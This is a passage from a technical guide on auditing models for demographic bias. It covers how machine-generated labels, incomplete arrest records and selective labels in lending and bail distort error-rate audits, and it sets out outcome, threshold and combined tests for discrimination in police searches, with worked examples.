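*False Confidence* (Juni, Feragen and Parikh, 2026) audited a model that outlines vertebrae and discs in MRI scans of the neck. The data came from a public collection of 1,255 scans. About 40% had expert ("gold") labels, and the rest had "silver" labels, which the developers' own model had produced and nobody had reviewed. The audited model was trained on 318 scans with gold labels and 480 with silver labels.

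To test whether the type of label affects an audit, the researchers scored the audited model's outlines of 76 test scans against two sets of labels. One set came from experts, and the other came from a second model trained only on gold labels.

| | Expert labels | Machine labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average Dice score | 0.897 | 0.973 |
| Difference between the best and worst age groups' median scores | 2.7 points | 0.6 points |
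| Standard deviation within groups | 0.058 | 0.014 |
| Significant differences by sex, race or age | 0 of 63 tests | 11 of 63 tests |

The audited model's outlines were the same in both columns. All 11 significant results concerned age, even though the age gap was smaller with the machine labels.

The score rose because the two models had learned partly from the same expert labels and tended to make the same mistakes. When the audited model drew a disc slightly too large, the machine label was often too large as well, so the mistake did not lower the score. This agreement also made the scores more uniform, with nearly every scan scoring about 0.97 against machine labels. A statistical test could then detect a slight tendency for scores to fall with age, which larger differences between scans had obscured when expert labels were used. Juni and colleagues call this false confidence.

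The fall in variance is probably not the whole explanation. The age gap and the standard deviation shrank by about the same proportion, so the ratio between them fell only slightly, from 0.47 to 0.43. The test compares the scans' ranks, so it depends on how consistently older patients' scans rank below younger patients'. A few very poor scores can raise the standard deviation without affecting the ranks much.

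The age trend seems real, because it ran in the same direction with both sets of labels and ageing makes the neck harder to outline. But Juni and colleagues consider it too small to matter clinically. Reporting only the 11 significant results would have made a difference of 0.6 points look like a serious problem. The trend would have been easy to miss in a report that gave only the share of scans scoring above 0.8, because the ratio between the age groups' shares was 0.952 with expert labels and 1 with machine labels.

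The audit was also small. Only about 20 of the 76 patients were Black, so finding no significant racial gap when the model was measured against expert labels is weak evidence that none exists.

Machine labels can also exaggerate a gap. In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) used 1,506 breast cancer scans, each with an expert outline and a machine outline of the tumour. They trained a model on expert labels for equal numbers of young, middle-aged and older patients. Its average Dice score against expert labels was 0.730 for patients aged 40 or under and 0.770 for the oldest group, a gap of 4.0 points. Scoring the same model against machine labels widened the gap by 40%, to 5.6 points.

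In this case, the model that produced the machine labels had trained on a different dataset, so it was less likely to share the audited model's mistakes. It also outlined tumours less accurately in young patients. The audited model therefore lost points when its outlines differed from wrong labels, and it lost more in the youngest group. The audited model's average score fell when the team switched to machine labels, whereas the average score in the neck study rose.

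When Parikh and colleagues trained a new model on the machine labels, the gap measured against expert labels grew by 66%, to 6.6 points. An organisation that both trains and tests on machine labels may therefore widen the gap and lose the ability to measure it.

Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, show how biased labels can hide a performance gap. They used 30,000 photographs of faces with outlines of their features, and shrank the outlines for some of the women while leaving the men's unchanged. They then trained models on the altered labels and compared how closely the models' predictions overlapped with the labels for men and women.

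| Share of women's outlines shrunk | Gap measured with altered labels | Gap measured with original labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 75% | 10.0 points | 17.0 points |

An auditor with only the altered labels would have thought the second model was slightly fairer, when its true gap was three times as large. Because more of the women's labels had been shrunk, the model learned to draw women's outlines too small, and matching labels with the same error raised its measured score. In another test, the researchers instead expanded half of the women's labels, and the measured gap was 8.3 points while the true gap was 1.7.

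Biased labels can make the measured gap larger or smaller than the true one, depending partly on whether the model has learned the same errors. An auditor therefore can't correct for them by assuming that the true gap is always larger or always smaller.

### Arrest records

When an official record serves as ground truth, label errors come from the people who decide what to record. Arrest is an imperfect proxy for offending, so some researchers test risk tools only on arrests for violent crime, where they expect police to have less discretion over whether to make an arrest.

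Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined this theory with police data on about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 US states between 2007 and 2016. Each incident involved one offender and one victim, each recorded as Black or white. The researchers calculated how often an incident led to an arrest.

| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
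|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

For robbery and assault, arrest records therefore miss a larger share of the incidents with Black offenders. Much of this difference comes from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In Nashville, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Police in each city arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates, but when the researchers combined the two cities, the rates differed by 15 percentage points.

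Police may put less effort into less serious crimes against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to cooperate. The researchers cannot separate these explanations with their data. When they controlled for details of the crime, the link between race and arrest depended on which cases they included. An offender being white was usually associated with a higher chance of arrest when the victim was white, but this association was weaker or negative when the victim was Black.

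A risk tool trained on arrests from both cities would probably underestimate the risk from people in Memphis, because more of their offences go unrecorded. It would probably also underestimate the risk from people who commit rape, compared with people who commit assault.

The police data include only crimes known to the police, and in 2019 victims reported about two in five violent victimisations. Police agencies may also record incidents differently from one another, and the data classify most Hispanic people as white.

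For drug offences, the bias seems to run the other way. An earlier paper by Fogliato and colleagues on biased outcome labels cites surveys in which white people were at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although Black people were more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. To correct for biased arrest data, an auditor needs evidence about the particular offence and place.

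### Bounds on the true rates

Even without knowing which outcomes are missing, an auditor can work out how much they could matter. The earlier paper by Fogliato and colleagues, from 2020, gives a way to do this. It assumes that the record never lists an outcome that didn't happen but misses some that did. Let *α* be the share of everyone in a group whose outcome happened but went unrecorded. With TP, FP, FN and TN as shares of the whole group, the true rates must lie within these limits:

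| Rate | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | (FP − *α*) / (FP + TN − *α*) | FP / (FP + TN − *α*) |
| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP + *α*) | (FN + *α*) / (FN + TP + *α*) |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | (TP + *α*) / (TP + FP) |

The limits come from assuming that the model flagged either everyone whose outcome is missing or none of them. The formulas apply as long as *α* exceeds neither FP nor TN, because these people must be among those recorded as having no outcome.

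In the lender example, suppose 40 people in Group A defaulted without the lender recording it. Group A has 1,000 members, so *α* is 0.04. Correcting their labels would move all 40 from false positives to true positives if the model had flagged them, or from true negatives to false negatives if it had flagged none of them. The table also shows a middle case, in which the model flagged 60% of them, the same share as among the recorded defaulters.

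| | As recorded | All 40 flagged | 24 of 40 flagged | None flagged | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 80/800 = 10% | 40/760 = 5.3% | 56/760 = 7.4% | 80/760 = 10.5% | 33% |
| False negative rate | 80/200 = 40% | 80/240 = 33% | 96/240 = 40% | 120/240 = 50% | 25% |
| Positive predictive value | 120/200 = 60% | 160/200 = 80% | 144/200 = 72% | 120/200 = 60% | 60% |

The gap in false positive rates remains, because Group A's rate can't exceed 10.5%, still far below Group B's 33%. The model also still misses a larger share of defaulters in Group A, at least 33% compared with 25% in Group B.

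The finding that a flag means the same thing in both groups holds only if the model flagged none of the 40, which would leave Group A's positive predictive value at 60%. If the model flagged any of them, that value is higher, and a flag is stronger evidence of default in Group A than in Group B.

Group B's record may be incomplete as well. The limits for one group don't depend on errors in the other, so the auditor can calculate them separately. If 40 defaults are missing from Group B too, its false positive rate lies between 29% and 36%, its false negative rate between 23% and 32%, and its positive predictive value between 60% and 68%. Both gaps in error rates still hold, but the gap in false negative rates barely does. With 46 missing defaults in each group, that gap could reverse if the model had flagged all the missing defaults in Group A and none in Group B. That combination is unlikely,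 and Fogliato and colleagues expect the extremes to be too pessimistic in general because missing cases probably have a range of scores.

### COMPAS with unrecorded offences

Fogliato and colleagues used the same method to ask whether the racial gaps in COMPAS would disappear if Black and white defendants actually reoffended at the same rate. They treated the record for Black defendants as complete and assumed that some white defendants had reoffended without being caught. Equal rates require *α* = 0.12 for white defendants, which is the difference between the recorded rates of 51.4% and 39.4%. Applied to ProPublica's counts, the formulas give:

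| | White defendants, recorded | White defendants, possible range | Black defendants, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 23% | 5% to 29% | 45% |
| False negative rate | 48% | 37% to 60% | 28% |
| Positive predictive value | 59% | 59% to 94% | 63% |

Neither gap in error rates can close, even though the base rates are now equal. Most ways of dividing the hidden reoffenders between flagged and unflagged defendants make the gaps larger than those ProPublica reported.

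The two error rate gaps also can't both be smaller than they appear. For white defendants, the true false positive rate is higher than the recorded one only if COMPAS flagged fewer than 23% of the hidden reoffenders, and the true false negative rate is lower than the recorded one only if it flagged more than 52% of them. This holds for any value of *α*, as long as only white defendants have unrecorded offences.

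Calibration is much easier to overturn. On the recorded arrests, a standard test found no significant difference between Black and white defendants with the same score (*p* = 0.49). Just 20 hidden white reoffenders, less than 1% of the white defendants, would make the difference significant if they all had a score of 8, where the racial difference was already largest. When the researchers allowed no more than about a tenth of the reoffenders at any score to be hidden, it took 30. In a different test, calibration might fail at *α* = 0.04 and would fail at 0.07 wherever the hidden reoffenders were.

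Missing outcomes can also make a calibrated tool look biased. The researchers built a risk tool from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it appeared to overestimate white offenders' risk of reoffending. If 6.9% of the white offenders who reoffended had escaped arrest, the tool could have been calibrated.

These calculations show that the defence of COMPAS as calibrated depends much more on the accuracy of arrest records than ProPublica's finding of unequal error rates does. A few wrong labels can break the equality that calibration requires, but it takes many to remove a 20-point gap in error rates. The calculations don't show that white defendants have more unrecorded offences, and the later data on robbery and assault suggest the opposite.

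### Checks for any set of labels

An auditor should first find out who or what produced each label, and whether that person or model knew the subject's group or the audited model's output. If a model produced the labels, the auditor should also check whether it shares training data with the audited model. Juni and colleagues suggest comparing the audited model's scores against expert labels with its scores against machine labels. If the scores are much higher and much less varied with the machine labels, those labels are too close to the model to serve as an independent standard.

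The most useful check is to have careful reviewers relabel a random sample from each group, without seeing the original labels or the model's output. The sample should include both flagged and unflagged people, since the effect of a wrong label depends on whether the person was flagged. The auditor can then compare the share of wrong labels across groups.

*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compares a language model's labels with those of individual human annotators, grouped by the annotators' own demographics. It uses chi-squared tests to estimate how easily chance could produce the observed differences in error rates. None of the 21 tests was significant after correction for the number of tests, although error rates in one dataset ranged from 25% to 39% across groups and prompts.

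Label quality can differ between groups even when the test finds no significant difference. If reviewers checked 200 labels per group and found 10 errors in one and 20 in the other, the result would fall just short of significance at the usual 5% threshold (*p* = 0.06), even though one group had twice as many errors. The auditor should therefore report each group's error rate.

The relabelled sample can also correct the results. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) compares three ways to use such a sample alongside labels from a language model. The auditor can use only the human labels, which gives unbiased but imprecise estimates. Replacing the machine labels with human ones wherever they exist is easy, but it leaves the errors in all the other cases. The third option is to use the sample to estimate the errors in the whole dataset. In its simplest form, with a random sample, this means:

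corrected rate = rate from all original labels + average of (checked label − original label) in the sample

Suppose the original labels give Group B a default rate of 34%. Among 200 randomly chosen borrowers from the group, the reviewers find 14 unrecorded defaults and 2 that the lender recorded by mistake. The correction is (14 − 2)/200, or 6 percentage points, so the estimate becomes 40%. For a false positive rate, the auditor would correct the number of flagged people who repaid and the total number who repaid, then divide the first by the second. More advanced versions can give some cases a higher chance of selection, as long as the auditor knows those chances and none is close to zero.

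If relabelling is impossible, a model can help find suspicious labels. In their study of altered outlines, Parikh and colleagues trained a model on part of the data, used it to predict the rest, and repeated this until every image had a prediction. They counted the places where the model confidently disagreed with the label. The suspected error rate was about 3% for both sexes when they had shrunk none of the women's outlines. It rose to 15% for women and stayed near 3% for men when they had shrunk half of the women's outlines. The method also showed that the labels were too small.

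The method worked less well when all the women's outlines were wrong, because the model had learned the error. It also can't distinguish bad labels from difficult images. In a set of skin photographs, the suspected error rate was 14% for lighter skin and 27% for darker skin before the team altered anything, and either cause could explain the difference. An auditor should therefore use the method to choose which labels to review, not to decide whether they are correct.

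For official records, the auditor can calculate the bounds with a plausible value of *α*. That value must come from another source, such as a survey of victims or a sample of closely investigated cases. When Fogliato and colleagues tried to estimate it from the COMPAS data alone, one set of assumptions implied that 12% to 18% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest, and another implied about 55%.

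If no outside evidence exists, the auditor can still report how many missing outcomes it would take to change each conclusion. Group A's false positive rate could reach Group B's 33% only if the lender had missed at least 560 defaults in Group A, nearly three times as many as it recorded. But 11 missed defaults among the Group A borrowers the model flagged would open a gap of more than 5 points in positive predictive value.

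## Auditing when outcomes are known for only some people

Until now, the lender's auditor has known what happened to all 2,000 borrowers, because the lender made the loans without using the model. If the lender starts refusing everyone the model flags, it will never learn whether those people would have repaid. Better record-keeping won't help, because there is no outcome to record. Researchers call the remaining outcomes "selective labels" because they exist only for people who received a certain decision. Courts have the same problem, since nobody can observe whether a defendant held in jail would have committed a crime if released.

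If the same 2,000 people applied under the new policy, the auditor would have these figures:

| | Approved and repaid | Approved and defaulted | Refused, outcome unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 720 | 80 | 200 |
| Group B | 400 | 100 | 500 |

The auditor can still calculate each group's approval rate and the share of approved borrowers who default. But the false positive and false negative rates depend on whether the refused applicants would have defaulted. If the auditor left those applicants out, the false positive rate would be 0% and the false negative rate 100% in both groups, because the model flagged none of the remaining applicants.

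The only missing number for each group is how many refused applicants would have defaulted. An auditor can estimate that number or put bounds on it in several ways, but each requires an assumption about who was refused.

### Predicting the missing outcomes

The auditor can train a model on the approved applicants and use it to predict whether the refused applicants would have repaid. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) sets out two conditions for this. Among applicants with the same recorded information, approval must be unrelated to whether they would repay. Every kind of applicant must also have some chance of approval.

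The first condition fails if loan officers act on information that is missing from the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) gives interviews and unlogged history as examples. If officers use such information well, the people they refuse are riskier than approved applicants who look the same in the data, and the predictions will be too optimistic.

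The lender fails the second condition because it refuses everyone the model flags. If the auditor assumed that refused applicants would default as often as approved ones in the same group, the estimated false positive rate would be 20% (180/900) in Group A and 50% (400/800) in Group B. The true rates are 10% and 33%. A more detailed prediction might be closer, but the auditor couldn't check it because there are no flagged borrowers with known outcomes.

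Coston and colleagues tried the approach on 7,414 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which had funded 45% of them. They simulated funding decisions and defaults from patterns in the real data so that every applicant had an outcome. Models trained with predicted outcomes for the unfunded applicants were more accurate across all applicants than models trained only on the funded ones. However, the simulated decisions depended only on recorded information, so the first condition was true by design and the experiment can't show whether it holds at the bank.

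The researchers also compared the average predicted risk of applicants from disadvantaged regions with that of other applicants. The gap looked smaller than it was when they counted only funded applicants. An auditor can avoid this mistake without estimating any missing outcomes, because the model can score refused applicants too.

In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) suggest relying on the experts who made the decisions when some cases are never approved. If the experts almost always refuse a certain type of case, their method treats those refusals as correct and fills in the missing outcomes to match. The researchers tested this on calls to a child maltreatment hotline, where workers choose which reports to investigate.

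Using experts' decisions to fill in missing outcomes may be reasonable when training a model, but it is dangerous in a bias audit. In an audit of a lending model, for example, it would count everyone the lender refused as a defaulter, making the false positive rate zero in both groups. De-Arteaga and colleagues recognise that experts may also agree because they share a bias.

### Bounds without any assumption

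The auditor can instead calculate each error rate twice, once assuming that every refused applicant would have defaulted and once assuming that every one would have repaid.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, if all would have defaulted | 0/720 = 0% | 0/400 = 0% |
| False positive rate, if all would have repaid | 200/920 = 22% | 500/900 = 56% |
| False negative rate, if all would have defaulted | 80/280 = 29% | 100/600 = 17% |
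| False negative rate, if all would have repaid | 80/80 = 100% | 100/100 = 100% |

The true rates must lie within these bounds, but the bounds are so wide that either group could have the higher rate. The bounds narrow when the lender refuses fewer people, or when the auditor compares two decision rules that agree in most cases.

In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) explains the second case with an example from his work for a company that made very small loans. When a new model would refuse someone a loan officer approved, the repayment record shows which was right, but there is no repayment record when the model would approve someone the officer refused. If both would refuse an applicant, the outcome doesn't affect the comparison, because both would be right or both would be wrong.

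Let *c* be the cost of refusing a reliable borrower, measured relative to the cost of a default. The difference in the average cost of errors between the officers and the model then lies in a range of this width:

(1 + *c*) × share of applicants whom the officers refused and the model would approve

Suppose the two errors count equally, and the applicants whom the officers refused but the model would approve make up 5% of all applicants. The range for the difference between the model's error rate and the officers' is then 10 percentage points wide, because either the officer or the model is wrong about each of these people, so each can shift the difference in either direction.

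### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

One loan officer might refuse an applicant whom another would approve. If a lender assigns applicants to officers at random, each officer sees a similar mix of people, so the lenient officers' records include outcomes for some applicants whom the strict officers would have refused.

Suppose the lender sends a random share of Group B's applicants to an officer who doesn't use the model. The officer approves 75% of them, and 30% of those borrowers default. Out of every 1,000 applicants, 525 repay, 225 default and 250 are refused. So, leaving chance variation aside, between 525 and 775 of every 1,000 Group B applicants would repay. The model approves only 400 of every 1,000. Even if only 525 would repay, it wrongly refuses at least 125 of them, a false positive rate of at least 24%. Group A's rate can't be higher than 22%. The auditor can therefore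 conclude, without guessing any outcomes, that the model refuses a larger share of reliable borrowers in Group B than in Group A.

In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) compare a model with human judges by using differences in the judges' leniency, a method they call contraction. In lending, for example, a lenient officer might approve 90 of 100 applicants and a strict one 70. The auditor takes the lenient officer's 90 borrowers, whose outcomes are known, and removes the 20 with the highest predicted risk under the model. The auditor then compares the default rate of the remaining 70 with that of the strict officer's 70. The method assumes that the model would also have refused the 10 people the lenient officer refused. Later work by Kleinberg and others on bail decisions also used the random assignment of judges.

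Contraction compares overall failure rates, but a bias audit needs error rates for each group. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, show how to get them. Let *μ* be the share of a group for whom the outcome would happen, *s* the share the model doesn't flag, and *ρ* the share who are not flagged and for whom the outcome would happen. Then:

false negative rate = *ρ*/*μ*

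false positive rate = 1 − (*s* − *ρ*)/(1 − *μ*)

For Group B, the auditor can read from the lender's records that *s* is 50% and *ρ* is 10%, so only *μ* is missing. If the model were not yet in use, *ρ* would be missing too.

The auditor can estimate *μ* by comparing default rates between strict and lenient officers and extending the trend to a hypothetical officer who approves everyone. Suppose 20% of borrowers default when officers approve 50% of Group B, and 30% default when officers approve 75%. A straight line through these points reaches 40% when everyone is approved. With *μ* at 40%, the formulas give a false negative rate of 25% and a false positive rate of 33%, as in the original data.

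Arnold and colleagues applied this to bail in New York City, where judges released 73% of defendants on average. They studied an algorithm that predicted whether a defendant would miss a court date or be rearrested. The algorithm did not use race, yet it recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants who would have behaved the same way. This difference accounted for about three quarters of the total racial gap in its recommendations. It came mainly from defendants who would have missed court or been rearrested, so it was mostly a gap in false negative rates.

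The estimate depends on how the trend continues beyond the most lenient judges, and differences in leniency help only if they are not mainly differences in skill. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example in which extending the trend fails badly, although the article is about a different use of such data. Three hypothetical judges decide whether people were negligent, and 60% of the people were. One judge finds 59% of people liable and is nearly always right, while another finds 51% liable and is often wrong. Among the people each judge clears, 7% and 55% respectively were negligent. A straight line through those two points, extended to a judge who clears everyone, would put the share of negligent people at over 300%.

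Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, work out when such data determine the missing rate exactly. With two officers, and among applicants with the same recorded information, their formula becomes:

*μ* = difference in the share of applicants approved who default / difference in the share approved

This is the default rate among the extra people whom the lenient officer approves. It equals the rate for everyone only if the applicants officers disagree about are, on average, as risky as the rest. Chen and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for most purposes and also derive bounds that don't need it.

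The example shows why. When officers approve half of Group B's applicants, 10% of all the group's applicants are approved and default. When officers approve three quarters, the figure is 22.5%. The formula gives 12.5/25, or 50%. But the lenient officers' records show that at least 52.5% of the group's applicants would repay, so at most 47.5% could default. The assumption must be false in this case, and an auditor who calculated the bounds first would notice.

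### Approving some cases at random

The most reliable remedy is for the lender to approve a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. If it approved one in ten, it would lend to 20 flagged applicants in Group A and 50 in Group B. If 12 of the 20 and 30 of the 50 defaulted, the auditor would multiply by ten and estimate 120 and 300 defaults among all the flagged applicants, which are the true numbers in the example. In practice, 20 loans would give only a rough estimate.

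The chance of approval can differ between applicants, as long as the lender records it and it is never zero. The auditor divides each observed outcome by that person's chance of approval, so an approved applicant who had a 5% chance counts as 20 people. Liu and colleagues show that random approval of this kind satisfies both conditions needed for predicting missing outcomes, because a random draw can't depend on anything the loan officer noticed.

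Random approval leads to 42 defaults in this example. IBM Research (2021) proposes weighing such losses against the better decisions the lender can make later with the extra information. A lender that does this might stop approving the least promising applicants altogether, which would leave the auditor with no outcomes for them. Courts have less freedom to experiment, since a judge can't release a murder suspect just to gather data for an audit.

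An organisation can also leave the decisions to people and randomise whether they see the model's advice. D'Amour describes a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues on trials of this kind. Suppose loan officers working alone approve 700 of 1,000 applicants, of whom 630 repay. Officers who see the model's advice approve 750 of another 1,000, of whom 690 repay. Because applicants were assigned at random, both groups should include about the same number of people who would repay a loan. The officers with the advice must therefore have refused about 60 fewer such people, even though the number refused in each group is unknown.

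An auditor can repeat this calculation for each protected group to see whether the advice helped one more than another. The calculation doesn't show how large the gap was to begin with. It also assumes that whether someone repays depends on whether they get the loan, but not on how the officer reached the decision or who else got one.

### Whether a better model exists

Sometimes an auditor wants to know whether the organisation could have used a fairer model that worked just as well. Under US employment law, an employer can lose a case if such an alternative exists. Liu and colleagues examine what an auditor can prove about this from selective labels. They measure fairness by the gap in selection rates and accuracy by the share of correct decisions in each group, so only accuracy depends on the missing outcomes.

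They prove that the auditor only needs to check the case where the existing model was right about every person whose outcome is unknown, rather than every possible set of missing outcomes. Suppose an alternative model disagrees with the existing one about 100 people in a group whose outcomes are known, and is right about 70 of them. It also disagrees about 20 people whose outcomes are unknown. Even if it is wrong about all 20, it is right about 70 of the 120 people, and the existing model is right about 50. An alternative that makes more correct decisions in this case for both groups, without widening the gap in selection rates, is better whatever the missing outcomes are. If no alternative does, the existing model might still be inferior, but the auditor can't prove it from the data.

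The result requires that, for every kind of applicant, some approved people repaid and others defaulted. It therefore doesn't cover a lender that refuses everyone it flags. Liu and colleagues show that the data determine the best available combinations of accuracy and fairness exactly, including for other measures, if everyone has some chance of approval and approval is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same recorded information. Their October 2026 draft does not yet apply the method to real data.

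### The outcome test

When none of these remedies is available, the auditor can ask whether the lender applied the same threshold to both groups, where the threshold is the lowest probability of repayment at which the lender will approve a loan. A lender that requires a 70% chance of repayment from one group but accepts 50% from another discriminates against the first.

The economist Gary Becker proposed looking for this by comparing success rates among approved applicants. If approved borrowers from one group repay more often, the lender may have approved only that group's best applicants. This comparison, called the outcome test, needs no information about refused applicants. In the lender example, 90% of approved borrowers in Group A repay and 80% in Group B, so the test suggests that the lender was stricter with Group A.

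The test can be wrong because the threshold determines how weak an approved applicant can be, while the repayment rate is an average over everyone approved. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives a simple example in which police search drivers for drugs, weapons and other contraband. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%, regardless of race. They find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of Black drivers, so the outcome test wrongly suggests that they search Black drivers on weaker evidence.

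The same can happen when risks vary smoothly. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, describe a hypothetical lender that approves every applicant with at least a 50% chance of repaying. Among approved borrowers, 71% of one group and 64% of the other repay, because the first group has more applicants well above the threshold.

### The threshold test

Simoiu and colleagues try to estimate the thresholds directly. Their model assumes that officers use what they can see to judge the probability that a stopped driver is carrying contraband, and search the driver if that probability is above a threshold that depends on the police department and the driver's race. In the model, these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 defined by its average and spread.

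For each race in each department, the model has three unknowns: the average, the spread and the threshold. The data supply only two figures, the share of drivers searched and the share of searches that find something, so many combinations of the unknowns would fit. To narrow them down, Simoiu and colleagues assume that the average and the spread each combine a race effect that is the same in every department with a department effect that is the same for every race. With four racial groups and 100 departments, this leaves 606 unknowns and 800 observed figures. The model also pulls estimates for departments with little data towards the overall pattern.

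They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014.

| Driver's race | Searched | Searches that found contraband | Estimated threshold | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% | 14–16% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% | 3–10% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% | 5–8% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% | 11–16% |

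Officers appear to have searched Black and Hispanic drivers on about half as much evidence as white drivers. The estimated evidence thresholds for searching Asian and white drivers are close, although the outcome test alone would suggest discrimination because searches of Asian drivers succeeded less often.

In Raleigh, the outcome test and the threshold test give opposite results. Officers found contraband in 16% of searches of Black drivers and 13% of searches of white drivers, which would suggest bias against white drivers. The threshold test estimates that officers searched Black drivers when the chance of finding contraband was at least 6%, but white drivers only when it was at least 9%. Simoiu and colleagues think the threshold test is right, partly because stops of Black drivers there were three times as likely to lead to a search prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband.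 Such searches succeed more often, so they raise the average success rate for Black drivers even if the threshold is no higher.

The estimates changed little when the researchers simulated officers whose thresholds varied from one stop to the next. Thresholds that vary with something linked to race are a bigger worry. If officers search more readily at night, when they also stop more Black drivers, the threshold test could wrongly indicate discrimination. The results also depend on the assumed shape of the risk distributions, which can't be confirmed from the data. Goel, who helped develop the test, makes this criticism with Gaebler.

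### Combining approval and success rates

Gaebler and Goel propose a test that needs only the approval rate and the success rate for each group. If a group is approved less often and its approved members succeed more often, the decision-maker held it to a stricter standard. If only one of these is true, the test is inconclusive.

Let *r* be the lender's estimate of the probability that an applicant will repay, and let *f*<sub>A</sub>(*r*) and *f*<sub>B</sub>(*r*) describe how common each value of *r* is in Groups A and B. They prove that a verdict is always correct if the ratio *f*<sub>B</sub>(*r*)/*f*<sub>A</sub>(*r*) is monotonic, which means that the share of applicants who belong to Group B either never falls or never rises as *r* increases.

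To see why this is enough, suppose the lender was no stricter with Group B than with Group A, so that Group B's threshold is the same or lower.

- If the ratio rises, Group B has more of its members among the safer applicants. At any shared threshold, the lender would approve at least as large a share of Group B as of Group A. Lowering Group B's threshold can only add approvals, so Group B can't have the lower approval rate.
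- If the ratio falls, Group B has more of its members among the riskier applicants. Above any shared threshold, its members would repay no more often than Group A's. Lowering Group B's threshold adds weaker applicants, so Group B can't have the higher repayment rate.

Either way, one half of the test fails. Both halves can be true only if Group B faced a higher threshold.

The condition tends to hold when good applicants are about equally hard to tell from bad ones in each group. If they are much easier to tell apart in one group, the test can wrongly indicate that a lender discriminated. In one of Gaebler and Goel's hypothetical cases, the lender again uses a 50% threshold for everybody. It approves 50% of the first group, of whom 62% repay, and 38% of the second, of whom 67% repay. The second group has a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate only because its risks are more spread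 out.

The test can even indicate discrimination against the wrong group. Simoiu and colleagues describe two groups of drivers, red and blue. Officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. These figures fit thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers, which would mean discrimination against red drivers. They fit thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers equally well, which would mean discrimination against blue drivers. No test that uses only these four figures can distinguish the two situations without an assumption about the distributions.

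Gaebler and Goel checked their condition on data about online loans, law students' bar exams, COMPAS scores and police stops, and found that it held approximately. They then simulated decisions with many pairs of thresholds. When the combined test was conclusive, it was nearly always right, while the outcome test often indicated discrimination against the group that was actually favoured. These results are encouraging, but Gaebler and Goel had to estimate some risk distributions from selective labels, such as repayment by approved borrowers only, and they lacked some of the information the real decision-makers had.

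Gaebler and Goel applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California law enforcement agencies in 2022. Because a search is unwelcome, discrimination here means searching members of a group on weaker evidence, or at a lower threshold. The test therefore checks whether officers search one group more often and with less success. It found discrimination against Black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32, and was inconclusive in nearly all the other cases. The outcome test alone would suggest that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people. Gaebler and Goel find this hard to believe given earlier research, but nobody knows the officers' true thresholds, so the California data can't show which test is more accurate.

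The findings concern only the decision to search someone, not the decision to stop them. The test doesn't measure how large the difference in standards was, and an agency may still have discriminated even if the test was inconclusive.

The combined test is inconclusive for the lender. Group B has a lower approval rate than the other group (50% against 80%), but its approved borrowers also repay less often (80% against 90%). The lender may have applied one standard to two groups with different risks, or a stricter standard to either group. If 92% of Group B's approved borrowers had repaid, the test would have shown that Group B faced the stricter standard. Even then, the auditor would not know how many reliable borrowers the lender had refused.

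## Stating how certain the result is

Even with correct outcomes for all 2,000 borrowers, the lender's results would depend partly on who happened to apply. Another 2,000 people from the same population would produce slightly different error rates. The auditor should therefore report a range of plausible values for each gap between the groups, and check that the audit set is large enough to support a conclusion.

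### An interval for the gap

The model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 reliable borrowers in Group A and 200 of the 600 in Group B, a gap of 23 percentage points. The standard error measures how much this gap would typically vary from one random sample to another. If *n* is the number of people in a group who repaid, it is:

√( FPR<sub>A</sub> × (1 − FPR<sub>A</sub>)/*n*<sub>A</sub> + FPR<sub>B</sub> × (1 − FPR<sub>B</sub>)/*n*<sub>B</sub> )

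= √(0.10 × 0.90/800 + 0.33 × 0.67/600) = 0.022, or 2.2 points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap, which here gives a range of 19 to 28 points. If auditors repeated the audit on many samples, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true gap. With a tenth of the borrowers and the same error rates, the interval would be about three times as wide, running from 10 to 37 points, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

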